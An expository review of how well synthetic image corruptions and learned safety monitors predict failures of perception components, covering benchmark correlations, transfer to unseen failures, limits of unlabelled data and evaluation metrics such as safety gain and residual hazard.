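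Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, tried to find out which corruptions best predict robustness to natural shifts. They took 40 corruptions and measured how much training a model on one made it robust to another. They used the results to group the corruptions into six categories, including blurs, changes in lighting and colour distortions. Selections with three corruptions from every category had an average correlation of 0.748 with five natural test sets, compared with 0.702 for ImageNet-C.

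Balance between the categories helped too. As the researchers made selections of 12 corruptions less balanced, the average correlation fell from 0.740 to 0.680. ImageNet-C was still the better predictor for ImageNetV2, with a correlation of 0.857 against 0.785, and Laugros and colleagues could not say why. These correlations are far higher than 0.24, probably because they come from a different set of models and use plain drops in accuracy, without Taori and colleagues' correction.

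Types of degradation overlap, so including four kinds of blur in a dataset may add much less variety than their number suggests. Even a better selection only improves the prediction of which model copes best.

*Failure or Drift?* (Thomas, Agnihotri and Keuper, 2026), which shares two authors with the segmentation study, reports a case where the ranking reverses. It tested software that works out a camera's path from its video, comparing two neural-network trackers, DPVO and DROID-SLAM, by how many metres their estimated paths deviated from the true one.

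The winner depended on how the researchers made the corruptions. With simple image operations, DPVO had the smaller error in 30 of 43 settings. With corruptions that take account of depth and the structure of the scene, DROID-SLAM won all 33. The researchers then compared combined effects, such as rain with lower contrast, with real drives:

| Synthetic effect | Real drive | Better tracker, synthetic | Better tracker, real |
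|---|---|---|---|
| Rain with contrast | Rainy afternoon | DROID-SLAM by 17.96 m | DROID-SLAM by 16.40 m |
| Fog with contrast | Winter morning | DROID-SLAM by 2.27 m | DROID-SLAM by 5.15 m |
| Brightness with contrast | Cloudy evening | DROID-SLAM by 5.51 m | DPVO by 10.85 m |

The closeness of the two rain figures does not support the accuracy claim, because the synthetic and real drives used different routes and cameras, and a gap between two trackers can stay the same while both get much worse. Thomas and colleagues state that none of their synthetic settings predicts the absolute error on real drives. They also used only one route for the synthetic tests and ran each condition once, so a repeat might change some of the smaller differences.

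Two studies have now found that a brightness function does not match real evening light. Engineers who need a monitor for night driving have particular reason to be wary of such functions.

### Whether a model loses the same accuracy

To test the accuracy claim for fog, researchers would ideally photograph a street in clear air, add artificial fog to one copy, and photograph the same street again in real fog of the same density. This is rarely possible. As *FogDrive* (2026) points out, light and traffic also change in real fog, researchers can't control its density, and there is usually no matching photograph of the scene in clear air. *FogDrive* provides about 660 driving scenes, each in clear weather and at visibilities of roughly 165, 100 and 50 metres. It keeps everything else identical by simulating the whole scene, so it cannot show how a model performs in real fog.

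Even "the same density" is hard to establish for most degradations. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) collects 59 degradation functions from three sources. Two functions from different toolkits are both called "Gaussian blur" and both have severities from 1 to 5, but the same number produces different amounts of blur. Becker and colleagues therefore measure how much each degraded image differs from its clean original. A photograph taken in real fog has no clean original, so these measures cannot place it on the same scale as the synthetic images.

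Blurred images that look similar can also have different causes. An out-of-focus lens blurs objects according to their distance, a moving camera smears them in one direction, and noise-reduction software may smooth the whole picture evenly. Becker and colleagues warn that a detector that copes with artificial Gaussian blur may fail when the camera moves. Failure labels based on the artificial blur would then be too optimistic for a monitor in a car on a rough road.

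A higher severity also does not always make the task harder. In Thomas and colleagues' tests with artificial rain, DROID-SLAM's error fell from 111.9 metres at the lightest setting to 87.9 metres at the heaviest. Engineers cannot assume that a component that fails in light artificial rain will also fail in heavy rain, so they have to test it in both artificial and real heavy rain.

Lighting and camera settings are easier to study than fog because researchers can change them at will. For *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) built a darkroom with a large screen, two ceiling lamps and a camera. They displayed 2,000 labelled photographs on the screen and photographed each one many times, with the lamps on or off and with different exposure times, apertures and sensitivities. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-ES, contains 202,000 images whose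 degradations come from a real lens and sensor.

These settings had a large effect on accuracy. ResNet-50, a common network, correctly classified 86.3% of the original photographs, 32.2% of the pictures taken with the camera's automatic exposure, and 80.1% of those taken with the best of 27 manual settings. Some of the pictures that worked best for the network looked so washed out that a person would struggle to recognise the object. This is a reason to be wary of severity limits that engineers choose by eye, as in the road-sign experiment.

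Baek and colleagues also retrained ResNet-50 in several ways and tested each version on artificial corruptions and on images they captured themselves. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Images used for retraining | Clean photographs | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 85.8 | 51.0 | 49.6 |
| Photographs with heavy digital changes | 85.5 | 57.4 | 49.1 |
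| Half ordinary photographs, half real captures | 86.0 | 51.8 | 55.8 |
| Real captures and heavy digital changes | 84.0 | 57.9 | 53.7 |

The artificial and real scores in the first row are only 1.4 points apart, but this doesn't support the accuracy claim because the close match was a coincidence of one version of one network. With heavy digital changes, the artificial score rises by 6.4 points while the real one falls slightly. If developers retrain a component on digitally altered images, its failure labels may therefore improve even though it performs no better on real images.

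The evidence is mixed. Another ResNet-50, trained with similar digital changes and on a larger collection of photographs, averaged 61.4% over the manual settings, compared with 50.2% for the plain version. The comparison does not show how much of the gain came from the digital changes. Laugros and colleagues cite earlier work in which robustness to artificial blur was a good predictor of robustness to real blur.

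A photograph of a screen is also a somewhat artificial test, since the screen gives off its own light. Baek, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, repeated the procedure with printed pictures under six kinds of lighting. With automatic exposure, one version of the large vision model DINOv2 got 74.5% right on the screen pictures and only 44.5% on the printed ones. Accuracy on two sets of real captures can therefore differ by 30 points, and an artificial dataset that matched one set would give a badly wrong estimate for the other. A claim that artificial data is accurate only makes sense for a particular camera in particular conditions.

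The same approach would work for lens dirt. Engineers can photograph a sign, smear grease on the lens and photograph the sign again to get a matched pair, which is rarely possible with fog. They could then add an artificial smear to the clean photograph and check whether the component makes the same mistake as it does with real grease. They can test some sensor faults in a similar way, for example by heating the camera, but this usually costs more.

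### Whether the monitor's risk levels carry over

Direct evidence for the monitor claim is scarce. How realistic artificial images look to people is a separate quality from how useful they are to a network. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026) measured the two separately. Detection results cannot show how real fog looks, so the study had people compare pairs of foggy images from two programs, with the density matched frame by frame. It used detection results to judge how useful the synthetic fog was for training. A monitor adds a further difficulty because it may rely on a detail that people overlook and that makes no difference to the component it monitors.

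Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather*, come closest to testing the claim. They edited photographs from the KITTI driving dataset to add fog, darkness, rain, falling snow and snow on the ground, and recorded the conditions in which three vehicle detectors reached an F1 score of 0.65. In 63% of the 4,201 conditions, the detectors differed in whether they reached that score. Predicting one detector's failures from another's record was wrong in about a third of cases, so failure labels are specific to the component that produced them.

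Li and colleagues' figures also show that a small error in the accuracy claim can make a label wrong. In medium fog with the strongest darkening, the three detectors scored 0.643, 0.663 and 0.667. Only the first misses the requirement. If real conditions raised the first score by 0.02 and lowered the other two by the same amount, all three labels would be wrong.

They then trained a system to predict, from a clear image of a new scene, which weather conditions would make a given detector fail there. The system had already been given results from other images of the same drive. Its predictions were correct for about 78% of the conditions, and for about 82% once the researchers had tested the detector on the new image in four conditions. It still wrongly predicted that the detector would work in about 16% of the conditions where the detector failed.

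A monitor in a car, by contrast, receives the foggy image itself and so has more information. On the other hand, all the weather was artificial, in both training and testing, and the roads were familiar. Li and colleagues write that it "remains open" whether their results carry over to natural weather on a new route. The same question applies to Vardal and colleagues' monitor, whose 92% also comes entirely from artificial conditions.

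Work on laser scanners suggests combining simulated and real data. *ReaLiTy and LADS* (2026) trained an object detector on different mixtures of clear, simulated-snow and real-snow scans. A limited set of real snow scans was enough to greatly improve the detector's results in snow. Simulated snow also helped, most of all when combined with real scans. The paper's explanation is that simulation adds variety in the positions and distances of objects, while real scans show how the sensor responds to snow. This result is for a component and may not hold for monitors, but it is a good reason to try a mixture.

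### Checking the match on a small real dataset

Engineers can test all of this for their own system without photographing every kind of weather. For the road-sign classifier, they could photograph 400 different signs in real fog with the car's own camera, record the visibility, and photograph the same signs again in clear air. They would label both sets by hand, then add artificial fog to the clear photographs at the recorded visibility. Because the signs and camera are the same, a difference in results between the real and artificial fog is more likely to come from the fog.

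They should first compare accuracy. Suppose the classifier gets 72% right in artificial fog and 61% in real fog. With 400 real photographs, the 95% margin of error on the 61% is about 5 points, so the true accuracy is very probably below the 70% needed for normal operation, which would make the label from the artificial fog wrong. With 100 photographs, the margin would be almost 10 points, too wide to tell whether the true accuracy is below 70%. Ten video frames of the same sign provide little more information than one photograph.

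The classifier also needs to be tested on the clear photographs. If it gets only 92% of them right, compared with 98% on its original test set, then some of the drop in accuracy comes from the new camera or the new signs, and making the artificial fog thicker would not fix that part.

A classifier can be similarly accurate in real and artificial fog but make different errors. Suppose it reads 60% of 400 signs correctly in each, and so misreads 160. If the two sets of errors were unrelated, about 64 signs would appear in both. If 140 do, the classifier is misreading mostly the same signs in both kinds of fog. Some signs are hard to read in any conditions, so an overlap slightly above 64 doesn't show that the artificial fog resembles real fog. A fairer baseline is the number of real-fog errors that also occur under artificial blur.

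The classifier's wrong answers can also reveal a mismatch between synthetic and real conditions. Heavy artificial haze pushes this classifier towards predicting 50. If it mostly predicts 80 in real fog, the errors there probably have a different cause. A monitor trained on condition labels may still work despite such a mismatch, since only the overall accuracy has to match, but one trained to predict individual errors would learn to flag the wrong signs.

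To test the monitor claim, the engineers run the monitor on the 400 real foggy photographs, group them by the risk level it reports, and calculate the classifier's accuracy within each group. If the monitor reports normal operation for 250 photographs and the classifier reads only 150 of those correctly, its accuracy is 60%, which is below 70% even with a margin of 6 points, so the monitor is passing conditions it should flag. The calculation must exclude the clear photographs, because the classifier gets nearly all of them right and including them would hide the problem.

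Foggy days are scarce, so it makes sense to use them for the conditions where the result is most uncertain. Li and colleagues chose artificial tests that would settle the most uncertain decisions, and needed an average of 69 tests instead of 729 to map where a detector fails under three combined effects. Engineers collecting real images could likewise concentrate on the visibilities at which the component's accuracy in artificial fog is close to a threshold.

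If the check fails, the engineers can adjust the severities, replace the transformation or add some of the real photographs to the monitor's training data. Any photograph they use in this way can no longer serve as an independent test, so they should set aside the photographs of some signs from the start. Very thick fog will probably remain underrepresented in the real photographs, because it is rare and dangerous to drive in. The engineers may therefore have to rely largely on artificial images for the conditions in which the car most needs a warning.

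## How a monitor behaves on failures it was not trained on

Even if artificial fog matched real fog perfectly, a monitor would still learn only from failures that engineers thought to produce. Whether an output is a failure depends on the input x, the component's output f(x) and the ground truth Ω(x). After deployment, any of these can differ from the training data.

An input may be degraded in a way the engineers did not include in the training data. Suppose a monitor was trained on haze and blur, and low sun puts a bright spot on the 3 of a 30 speed-limit sign, causing the classifier to output 80. The rest of the image is sharp and has strong contrast. Training images like this were nearly always in the normal-operation band, so the monitor probably won't raise an alarm.

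The classifier may also misread a clean photograph. In the road-sign experiment, it misread about 66 of the 4,110 clean test photographs, all 4,110 of which have the condition label "normal operation". Labels recording whether the classifier was right would mark these errors, but 66 photographs are few to learn from. The uncorrupted runway test set used by Dario and colleagues also contained images outside the model's scope.

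In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) tried to catch errors that an image classifier makes with high confidence by combining its confidence with a measure of how unusual the image's internal features are. Comparing those features with the whole training set worked well enough on artificial corruptions but was misleading on natural shifts, such as artistic renderings of familiar objects. Comparing them only with training images of the predicted class still tracked the errors on natural shifts. For example, a 30 sign that the classifier mistakes for an 80 may look ordinary among all road signs but unusual among 80 signs. A team that tested only on artificial corruptions would have had little reason to choose the class-specific comparison.

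Sometimes the correct answer changes while the input stays the same. Suppose a model classifies patients' blood pressure as "normal" or "high", and new guidelines lower the threshold from 140 to 130. For a patient at 135, the output "normal" is right before the change and wrong after it. A monitor that receives only the patient's record and the model's output has to give the same verdict both times, because neither has changed.

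Finally, the component can change. Developers might retrain the sign classifier on hazy photographs, making it reliable in haze but more likely to misclassify signs at dusk. The old monitor would still warn in haze but not at dusk.

### Detecting blur instead of failure

A monitor can do well in tests without learning much about the component. Suppose engineers run a classifier on 1,000 clean images and 1,000 blurred ones:

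| Images | Classifier right | Classifier wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 980 | 20 |
| Blurred | 400 | 600 |

A detector that measures only sharpness flags every blurred image. It catches 600 of the 620 errors, or 97%, and its AUROC is 0.84. But it cannot distinguish the 400 blurred images that the classifier got right from the 600 it got wrong. On the blurred images alone, its AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing.

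To test this, the engineers should compare the component's failures with its successes on images with the same type and severity of degradation. They should also run a plain sharpness meter on the whole test set to see how much of the monitor's score such a shortcut could explain.

The comparison suits monitors trained on right-or-wrong labels, but a perfect monitor trained on condition labels would score exactly 0.5, because every image in a dataset has the same label. Engineers can test that kind of monitor with a degradation that changes the picture's appearance but hardly affects the component. If the sign classifier is still 97% accurate under a strong orange tint and the monitor reports high risk, the monitor is reacting to the unusual colour.

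Tests of robot monitors allow a similar shortcut, because an attempt often ends as soon as the robot succeeds, while a failed attempt runs until the time limit. In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026), the number of planning steps alone predicted failure with an AUROC of 1.000 on one benchmark. *EgoOddball* (2026) tested a detector whose only input was elapsed time. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on failures and on successes) was 0.965 when episodes stopped at success and 0.500 when all episodes ran for the same time.

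*Beyond Uncertainty* (Pham, Cao and Huynh, 2026) tested whether its monitor had merely learned to recognise corrupted images. The monitor checks a network that outlines surgical instruments in video of robotic operations. It uses 22 measurements, including the network's confidence, the outline's shape, the outline's change since the previous frame and the sharpness of the picture. A frame counted as a failure if the intersection over union between the network's outline and a hand-drawn one was below 0.75.

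On corrupted frames alone, the monitor's AUROC was 0.946, compared with 0.594 for entropy, a standard measure of the network's own uncertainty. The monitor therefore does more than separate corrupted frames from clean ones. But the frames had five severities, and a monitor that only measured severity would also score well. Within single severities, the AUROC was between 0.807 and 0.861, still far better than guessing. However, each severity mixes six types of corruption, and recognising the most harmful type could account for part of the score.

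### Training on some corruptions and testing on others

Some of the most detailed evidence on unseen corruptions concerns classifiers, not monitors. Developers often alter a classifier's training images to make it more robust, a practice called data augmentation. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, asked how much the benefit depends on similarity between those alterations and the corruptions in the test. They started with nine simple alterations, such as shifting the picture or changing its colours, and trained classifiers with all 512 possible selections. For each selection, they measured the distance to a test corruption c:

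d = min ‖φ(a) − φ̄(c)‖

Here φ(a) is the average change that an altered version a causes in a network's internal features, and φ̄(c) is the average change that the corruption causes. The minimum is over 100,000 random alterations. Mintun and colleagues used the closest alteration instead of the average one because a classifier may need only a few similar examples. In a separate test, a classifier's error on one kind of noise stayed low until almost none of the training images had that noise.

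The rank correlation between this distance and the classifier's error was above 0.6 for 12 of 15 corruptions. For instance, superimposing shifted copies of a picture, which looks like motion blur, helped classifiers with motion blur even though their training included no blur function. Colour changes did not help.

Mintun and colleagues then designed 30 new corruptions and kept the ten least similar to those in ImageNet-C. They set the severities so that an ordinary classifier would have about the same error rate on both sets. The figures are error rates in per cent.

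| Training images | ImageNet-C | Ten dissimilar corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Standard augmentation | 58.1 | 57.7 |
| AutoAugment (automatically chosen alterations) | 55.0 | 55.7 |
| Patch Gaussian (patches of noise) | 49.3 | 56.6 |
| AugMix (mixtures of simple alterations) | 49.2 | 52.4 |

Training on images with patches of noise cut the error by 8.8 points on ImageNet-C but by only 1.1 on the new corruptions. AugMix, which uses a broader mixture of distortions, cut it by 8.9 points on ImageNet-C and 5.3 on the new corruptions. The two methods would have looked about equally good if tested only on ImageNet-C.

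By analogy with image classifiers, a monitor trained on Gaussian blur may cope with motion blur but not with glare. The analogy is imperfect, because a classifier learns to ignore damage to the picture and a monitor has to respond to it. Still, Mintun and colleagues recommend setting aside some types of corruption for the final test, just as researchers set aside some images, and this advice applies equally well to monitors.

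Pham and colleagues did this with their surgical monitor. They trained it on five types of corruption, tested it on the sixth, and repeated this for each type:

| Monitor's training frames | AUROC on corrupted frames |
|---|---|
| Clean frames only | 0.753 |
| Five types, tested on the sixth | 0.814 |
| All six types | 0.827 |

The monitor performed almost as well when a corruption type was left out of training. Entropy scored only 0.481 in the same test, slightly worse than guessing. But the monitor reached 0.753 without any corrupted training frames, so the degraded data added fairly little to its ability. The missing types also resembled types that remained in training. When Pham and colleagues held out motion blur, for example, the monitor still trained on Gaussian blur. Mintun's results suggest that holding out both would be a harder test.

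All the test frames came from three videos. When Pham and colleagues accounted for this on the clean frames, the 95% interval for the monitor's AUROC ran from 0.69 to 0.99. The monitor was also far from ready for an operating theatre. With one threshold for all conditions, it raised false alarms on 40.4% of the correctly outlined frames at severity 3 and missed half of the failures at severity 1. Separate thresholds for each severity evened out the misses but doubled the overall false-alarm rate on corrupted frames to 34.2%. They also require knowing the severity, which is unknown for a real video.

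Han and Zhang (2024), in *Unveiling AI's Blind Spots*, trained each monitor on one source of errors and tested it on all nine. The sources were clean images, four types of corruption and four types of adversarial attack (tiny changes calculated to fool the classifier). They split the data by original photograph, so no copy of a test image could appear in the training data. They scored each monitor by its balanced accuracy averaged over the nine sources, where guessing would score 50%.

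Monitors trained on adversarial images did best, and they learned more from light changes than from strong ones. On small photographs, a monitor trained on the lightest version of one attack scored 74.3%, while one trained on the strongest version scored 49.7%. A monitor trained on the lightest speckle noise scored 66.2%. Han and Zhang attribute the advantage of light changes to lightly altered images lying close to the boundary between right and wrong answers, which helps show where that boundary is. This is another reason to include mild degradations at which the component only just begins to fail.

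The average includes the source each monitor trained on, so it slightly overstates the transfer. The best monitor, built on these findings, scored only 70.4% on larger photographs, compared with 65.1% for a simple threshold on the classifier's confidence. Failure patterns carry over from one source to another, but the monitors leave much of each pattern unlearned.

Many monitor experiments don't test transfer to new kinds of failure. In *FailSAE*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) corrupted their training and test images in the same four ways, so their monitor's AUROC of 0.814 on ImageNet doesn't measure how well it would perform on a fifth kind of corruption.

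The best monitor can also depend on how common each corruption is. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (2026) compared scores for detecting an image classifier's errors under 15 corruptions. In 14 of 18 comparisons, one score did better than the other on every corruption in one set of images. A second set confirmed only 10 of those results, and in one case it showed that the score that had done worse was better for some mix of corruptions. Engineers who choose a monitor by its average performance on a benchmark should therefore check the result for each corruption separately.

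### What unlabelled data cannot reveal

Better monitors cannot remove every one of these problems. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proved a limit that applies even with unlimited data. The accuracy of a classifier f in operation is

accuracy = Σ p(x) · p(y = f(x) | x)

where the sum runs over all possible inputs. The first factor, p(x), is how often each input occurs, and anyone can estimate it by watching the inputs arrive. The second is the probability that the classifier's answer to that input is correct. Unlabelled inputs contain no direct information about it, and the old labelled data helps only if something connects the old conditions with the new ones. Garg and colleagues showed that accuracy can be worked out for an arbitrary classifier only if the assumptions about the shift, together with the available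 data, determine the probability of each correct answer given the input.

Suppose a clinic's model predicts flu for every patient with a fever and no flu for everyone else. Among 1,000 patients in the development data, it was right 80% of the time. Later the share of patients with a fever rises from 32% to 50%, and there are two possible reasons:

- A telephone service has started sending feverish callers to the clinic. Half of the patients with a fever have flu, as before.
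- There is a flu outbreak. Flu causes a fever in 80% of cases, as before, but half of all patients now have it.

| Out of 1,000 patients | Development data | Telephone service | Flu outbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a fever | 320 | 500 | 500 |
| With a fever and flu | 160 | 250 | 400 |
| Without a fever | 680 | 500 | 500 |
| Without a fever but with flu | 40 | 29 | 100 |
| Model's accuracy | 80% | 72% | 80% |

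If the clinic wants an alarm below 75%, it should sound in the first case and not in the second. But in both cases the monitor receives records of 500 patients with a fever and 500 without, and the model's predictions are the same, so no calculation on those 1,000 records can produce 72% in one case and 80% in the other. Garg and colleagues prove more generally that a method which consistently gives the right error rate under one kind of shift gives the wrong one under the other.

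Degraded datasets get around the limit by supplying an assumption. Write e = 1 when the component is wrong. Training a monitor on right-or-wrong labels from degraded data assumes that, for the images it will meet,

P(e = 1 | x) in operation = P(e = 1 | x) in the degraded data

The monitor's training assumes that images that look the same are equally likely to be failures in the degraded data and in deployment. Glare creates images that the degraded data does not contain, so training gives the monitor no guidance on them. New medical guidelines or a retrained component change how likely a given input is to be a failure in deployment. For errors on clean images, the assumption may hold, but the monitor can still fail to learn what sets those errors apart.

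Garg and colleagues point out that engineers must know a lot about a shift before they can simulate it. They tested this with the difference of confidences, the estimator Guillory and colleagues had favoured. They fitted it to labelled data with natural and artificial shifts, then applied it to subtypes absent from that data. On photographs of living things, the fitting cut the average error of the accuracy estimate from 24.4 points to 13.3. Labelled shifted data therefore helped even with unfamiliar subtypes, but the estimates were still poor. Garg's own method got the error down to 10.2 without any labelled shifted data. It chooses a confidence threshold that matches the known error rate on familiar data, then counts how many new inputs fall below it. This method also depends on an assumption about the shift, as the proof shows it must.

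### How a better component can weaken its monitor

Suppose a classifier makes 80 errors in haze and 20 in glare, and its monitor catches 90% of the haze errors and 10% of the glare errors, or 74 of the 100. After retraining, the classifier makes 20 errors in haze and still 20 in glare. The monitor now catches 20 of the 40, so its catch rate has fallen from 74% to 50%, although neither the monitor nor the weather has changed. The car is still safer overall because the number of missed errors falls from 26 to 20.

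Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, found that the car can also become less safe. They trained a neural network to drive in a simulator and saved it at five stages. A separate emergency brake used a laser scanner to detect obstacles. It followed fixed rules, so this was not a learned monitor, and no degraded data was involved. Terrosi and colleagues ran each version of the driver through 2,400 scenarios, then replayed the crashes to find out how many the brake would have prevented. The crash rate with the brake is

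crash rate with brake = crash rate without brake × (1 − share of crashes prevented)

The table compares the second and fifth versions in heavy traffic:

| | Second version | Fifth version |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per km without the brake | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Share of crashes prevented | 75% | 60% |
| Crashes per km with the brake | 0.17 | 0.20 |

The fifth version drove more safely than the second on its own, but with the brake it crashed 18% more often. It had learned to avoid many of the situations that the brake handled well, so a larger share of its remaining crashes were ones the brake could not prevent. Across all traffic conditions, an engineer who assumed that the brake still prevented the same share of crashes would have predicted 0.107 crashes per kilometre, but the actual rate was 0.174.

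Terrosi and colleagues say this proves that the effect exists but does not show how common it is. The simulated car was far more dangerous than anything allowed on a road, and their set-up did not let the brake cause crashes. More training also usually helped. With the brake, the fifth version still crashed less often than the first in every traffic condition. Developers therefore have to test the component and its monitor together after every update, because a figure for the monitor alone goes out of date.

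A learned monitor can also lose accuracy when the component it monitors is replaced, because its labels record the old component's failures. The evidence on how much this matters is mixed. Han and Zhang tested 324 monitors trained on one of two image classifiers on the other, which had a different architecture but the same training data. Most did about as well as before. When Pham and colleagues moved their monitor to a general-purpose segmentation model, its AUROC was 0.930, against 0.997 for a monitor trained on that model's own failures. The model's entropy alone scored 0.988, so a hospital would have done better using entropy, which needs no trained monitor, than keeping the old monitor. Li and colleagues also found that one vehicle detector's failures were often a poor guide to another's.

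### What developers can do

Training on a wider range of degradations helped Mintun's classifiers, and Pham's monitor did nearly as well on a new corruption as on familiar ones. Schelter and colleagues, and Deng and Zheng, also had some success with errors outside their training data. These results are a reason to vary the degradations, but variety cannot prepare a monitor for a change in the correct answer.

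A performance predictor's estimate should have error bars, because it might report 81% accuracy whether that figure is well supported or an extrapolation. Elder, Arnold and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Prediction Intervals for Model Performance*, trained another model to estimate how far off the predictor is likely to be. They trained it on simulated shifts in other tabular datasets, where the true accuracy was known. One of its most useful inputs was how easily a classifier could tell the new data from the old.

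To simulate shifts for training, Elder and colleagues split each table on one column, such as age above or below 40, and changed the proportions. They then tested the error bars on a different kind of shift, in which they removed 50% to 70% of the rows according to how closely they resembled a randomly chosen one. A cost function penalised bars that were too narrow or too wide:

cost = α · max(δ − u, 0) + (1 − α) · max(u − δ, 0)

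Here δ is the predictor's actual error, u is the size of the error bar, and a higher α penalizes narrow bars more heavily. On the unfamiliar kind of shift, the main predictor had an average loss of 0.97, compared with 1.16 for a bar of constant width. On the kind used in training, the losses were 1.33 and 1.83, so the predictor kept an advantage on the unfamiliar kind, but a smaller one.

Both kinds of shift changed which rows were present, but not the correct answer for any row. In the clinic example, these error bars can indicate that patients have become unusual, but they would be the same size whether or not a diagnosis had changed its meaning.

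**A monitor can decline to judge unfamiliar inputs.** In *Detecting and Mitigating Test-time Failure Risks via Model-agnostic Uncertainty Learning*, Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum (2021) trained a group of models to predict another model's errors. If an input lies where right and wrong answers are mixed, the system can pass it to a person. If it lies far from any training data, the better long-term response is to collect more examples like it. They found that their method predicted failures better than strong alternatives on synthetic and real data. The method could stop a monitor from treating glare as safe, but like out-of-distribution detection, it would miss confident errors on ordinary signs.

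A monitor can adapt to unfamiliar failures if it can check its forecasts against later outcomes. *Monitor and Recover* (2025) describes a monitor that predicts whether a machine is about to break a safety rule, with a statistical guarantee that holds under any distribution shift. This is consistent with Garg's proof because the underlying technique, adaptive conformal prediction, compares each forecast with what then happened and becomes more cautious after a miss. The technique works for a vehicle's distance from an obstacle, which the vehicle can measure a second later. It is less suited to errors such as a misread speed limit, for which the vehicle may never receive a correction.

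The data needs relabeling every time the component is updated, but engineers can reuse the stored degraded images and repeat only the later steps of Vardal and colleagues' method. The same approach works for the blood-pressure model, provided somebody knows that the guidelines have changed and corrects the old diagnoses first. If nobody knows, the only way to find out is to have people label a sample of recent inputs.

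## Measuring whether the monitor makes the system safer

A monitor can be right almost all the time without making a car any safer. If a road-sign classifier misreads one frame in a hundred, a monitor that never raises an alarm is right on about 99% of frames. It scores higher on accuracy than a monitor that is right on about 92%, even though it catches no errors. Accuracy also counts a missed error, which may lead to a crash, the same as a false alarm.

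Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures instead. (This is the same team that simulated a perfect out-of-distribution detector.) In the simplest version, each measure is a share of all n inputs in a test. With f(x) for the component's output, Ω(x) for the ground truth, and m(x) = 1 when the monitor raises an alarm, they are

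safety gain: SG = (number of inputs with f(x) ≠ Ω(x) and m(x) = 1) / n

residual hazard: RH = (number of inputs with f(x) ≠ Ω(x) and m(x) = 0) / n

availability cost: AC = (number of inputs with f(x) = Ω(x) and m(x) = 1) / n

Safety gain is the share of the component's outputs that are errors the monitor catches, and residual hazard is the share that are errors it misses, so the two add up to the component's error rate. Availability cost is the share of outputs that are correct but lost to false alarms. Dividing safety gain by the error rate gives the monitor's catch rate, and dividing availability cost by the share of correct outputs gives its false-alarm rate.

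### When failures are rare

A hypothetical drive has 10,000 frames, of which 100 are hazardous. The monitor correctly classifies 92% of the hazardous frames and 92% of the safe ones. It raises 92 true alarms, misses 8 hazards and raises 792 false alarms (8% of the 9,900 safe frames), so only about one alarm in ten is justified. As fractions of all frames, the safety gain is 0.0092, the residual hazard 0.0008 and the availability cost 0.0792.

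The same monitor looks far better on a test set with more hazards. In the road-sign experiment, 10 of the 25 degraded datasets (40%) fell below the "normal" band. In the table, the hypothetical monitor stays the same and only the share of hazardous frames among the 10,000 changes.

| Hazardous frames | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9 | 799 | 1% |
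| 1% | 92 | 792 | 10% |
| 10% | 920 | 720 | 56% |
| 40% | 3,680 | 480 | 88% |

The 40% reflects the severities that Vardal and colleagues chose, not how often a driver meets such conditions.

Engineers can correct for the difference. They first calculate the two rates that don't depend on the share of hazardous frames. In the bottom row, the safety gain is 0.368 and the availability cost 0.048, so the catch rate r is 0.368/0.4, or 92%, and the false-alarm rate q is 0.048/0.6, or 8%. They then put in π, the share of frames that they expect to be hazardous in operation:

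SG = π · r

RH = π · (1 − r)

AC = (1 − π) · q

share of alarms that are true = πr / (πr + (1 − π)q)

With π = 1%, these formulas give the result for the drive above. They also show that the monitor's false-alarm rate would have to fall from 8% to about 0.9% for half of its alarms to be true at the same catch rate.

This assumes that both rates stay the same on the road, but they may not. A grid of severities contains many borderline images, whereas most safe frames on a real drive are clear. If the monitor raises false alarms on 2% of 9,500 clear frames and on 25% of 400 safe frames with light haze, the total is 290 false alarms instead of 792. It is therefore better to calculate the rates separately for each condition and weight them by how often the condition occurs. Weather records can supply some of those frequencies. For the rest, engineers can label a random sample of ordinary driving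 or try a range of values for π.

Vardal's 92% can't be used in the formulas because it is the share of risk bands that were correct. Measuring the safety gain would require comparing the monitor's alarms with the classifier's answer on each image.

### Half the errors, at a price

Dario and colleagues applied the three measures to a detector that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They trained it on 6,410 computer-generated images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 others. An image counted as an error if the detector missed the runway, reported one that wasn't there, or placed its box too loosely. By this strict standard, the detector erred on 20.2% of the original, uncorrupted test images.

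Three monitors, one of each type, monitored it. The design-domain monitor checked the aircraft's position and attitude against the specified landing conditions. The input monitor measured four properties of the image, such as brightness and the amount of edges, and rejected images whose values were extreme compared with those of the training images. The model-scope monitor compared the detector's internal features with those from correct detections. The last two columns of the table below are calculated from the published figures.

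| Monitor | SG | RH | AC | Errors caught | Correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design domain | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 23% | 20% |
| Input | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 20% | 19% |
| Model scope | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 20% | 8% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 48% | 39% |

Together, the three monitors rejected 41% of the images. They caught 48% of the errors and wrongly rejected 39% of the correct outputs, or 31% of all images. Rejecting 41% of the images at random would catch 41% of the errors and lose 41% of the correct outputs, so the monitors did only a little better than chance. Among the outputs they let through, 17.7% were wrong, compared with 20.2% with no monitor. Only the model-scope monitor was clearly better than random rejection on its own.

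Dario and colleagues found that combining monitors gave nearly the sum of their separate gains, and they take this as evidence that the types complement each other. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because any three independent monitors with these catch rates, even ones that flag outputs at random, would together catch about 51% of the errors.

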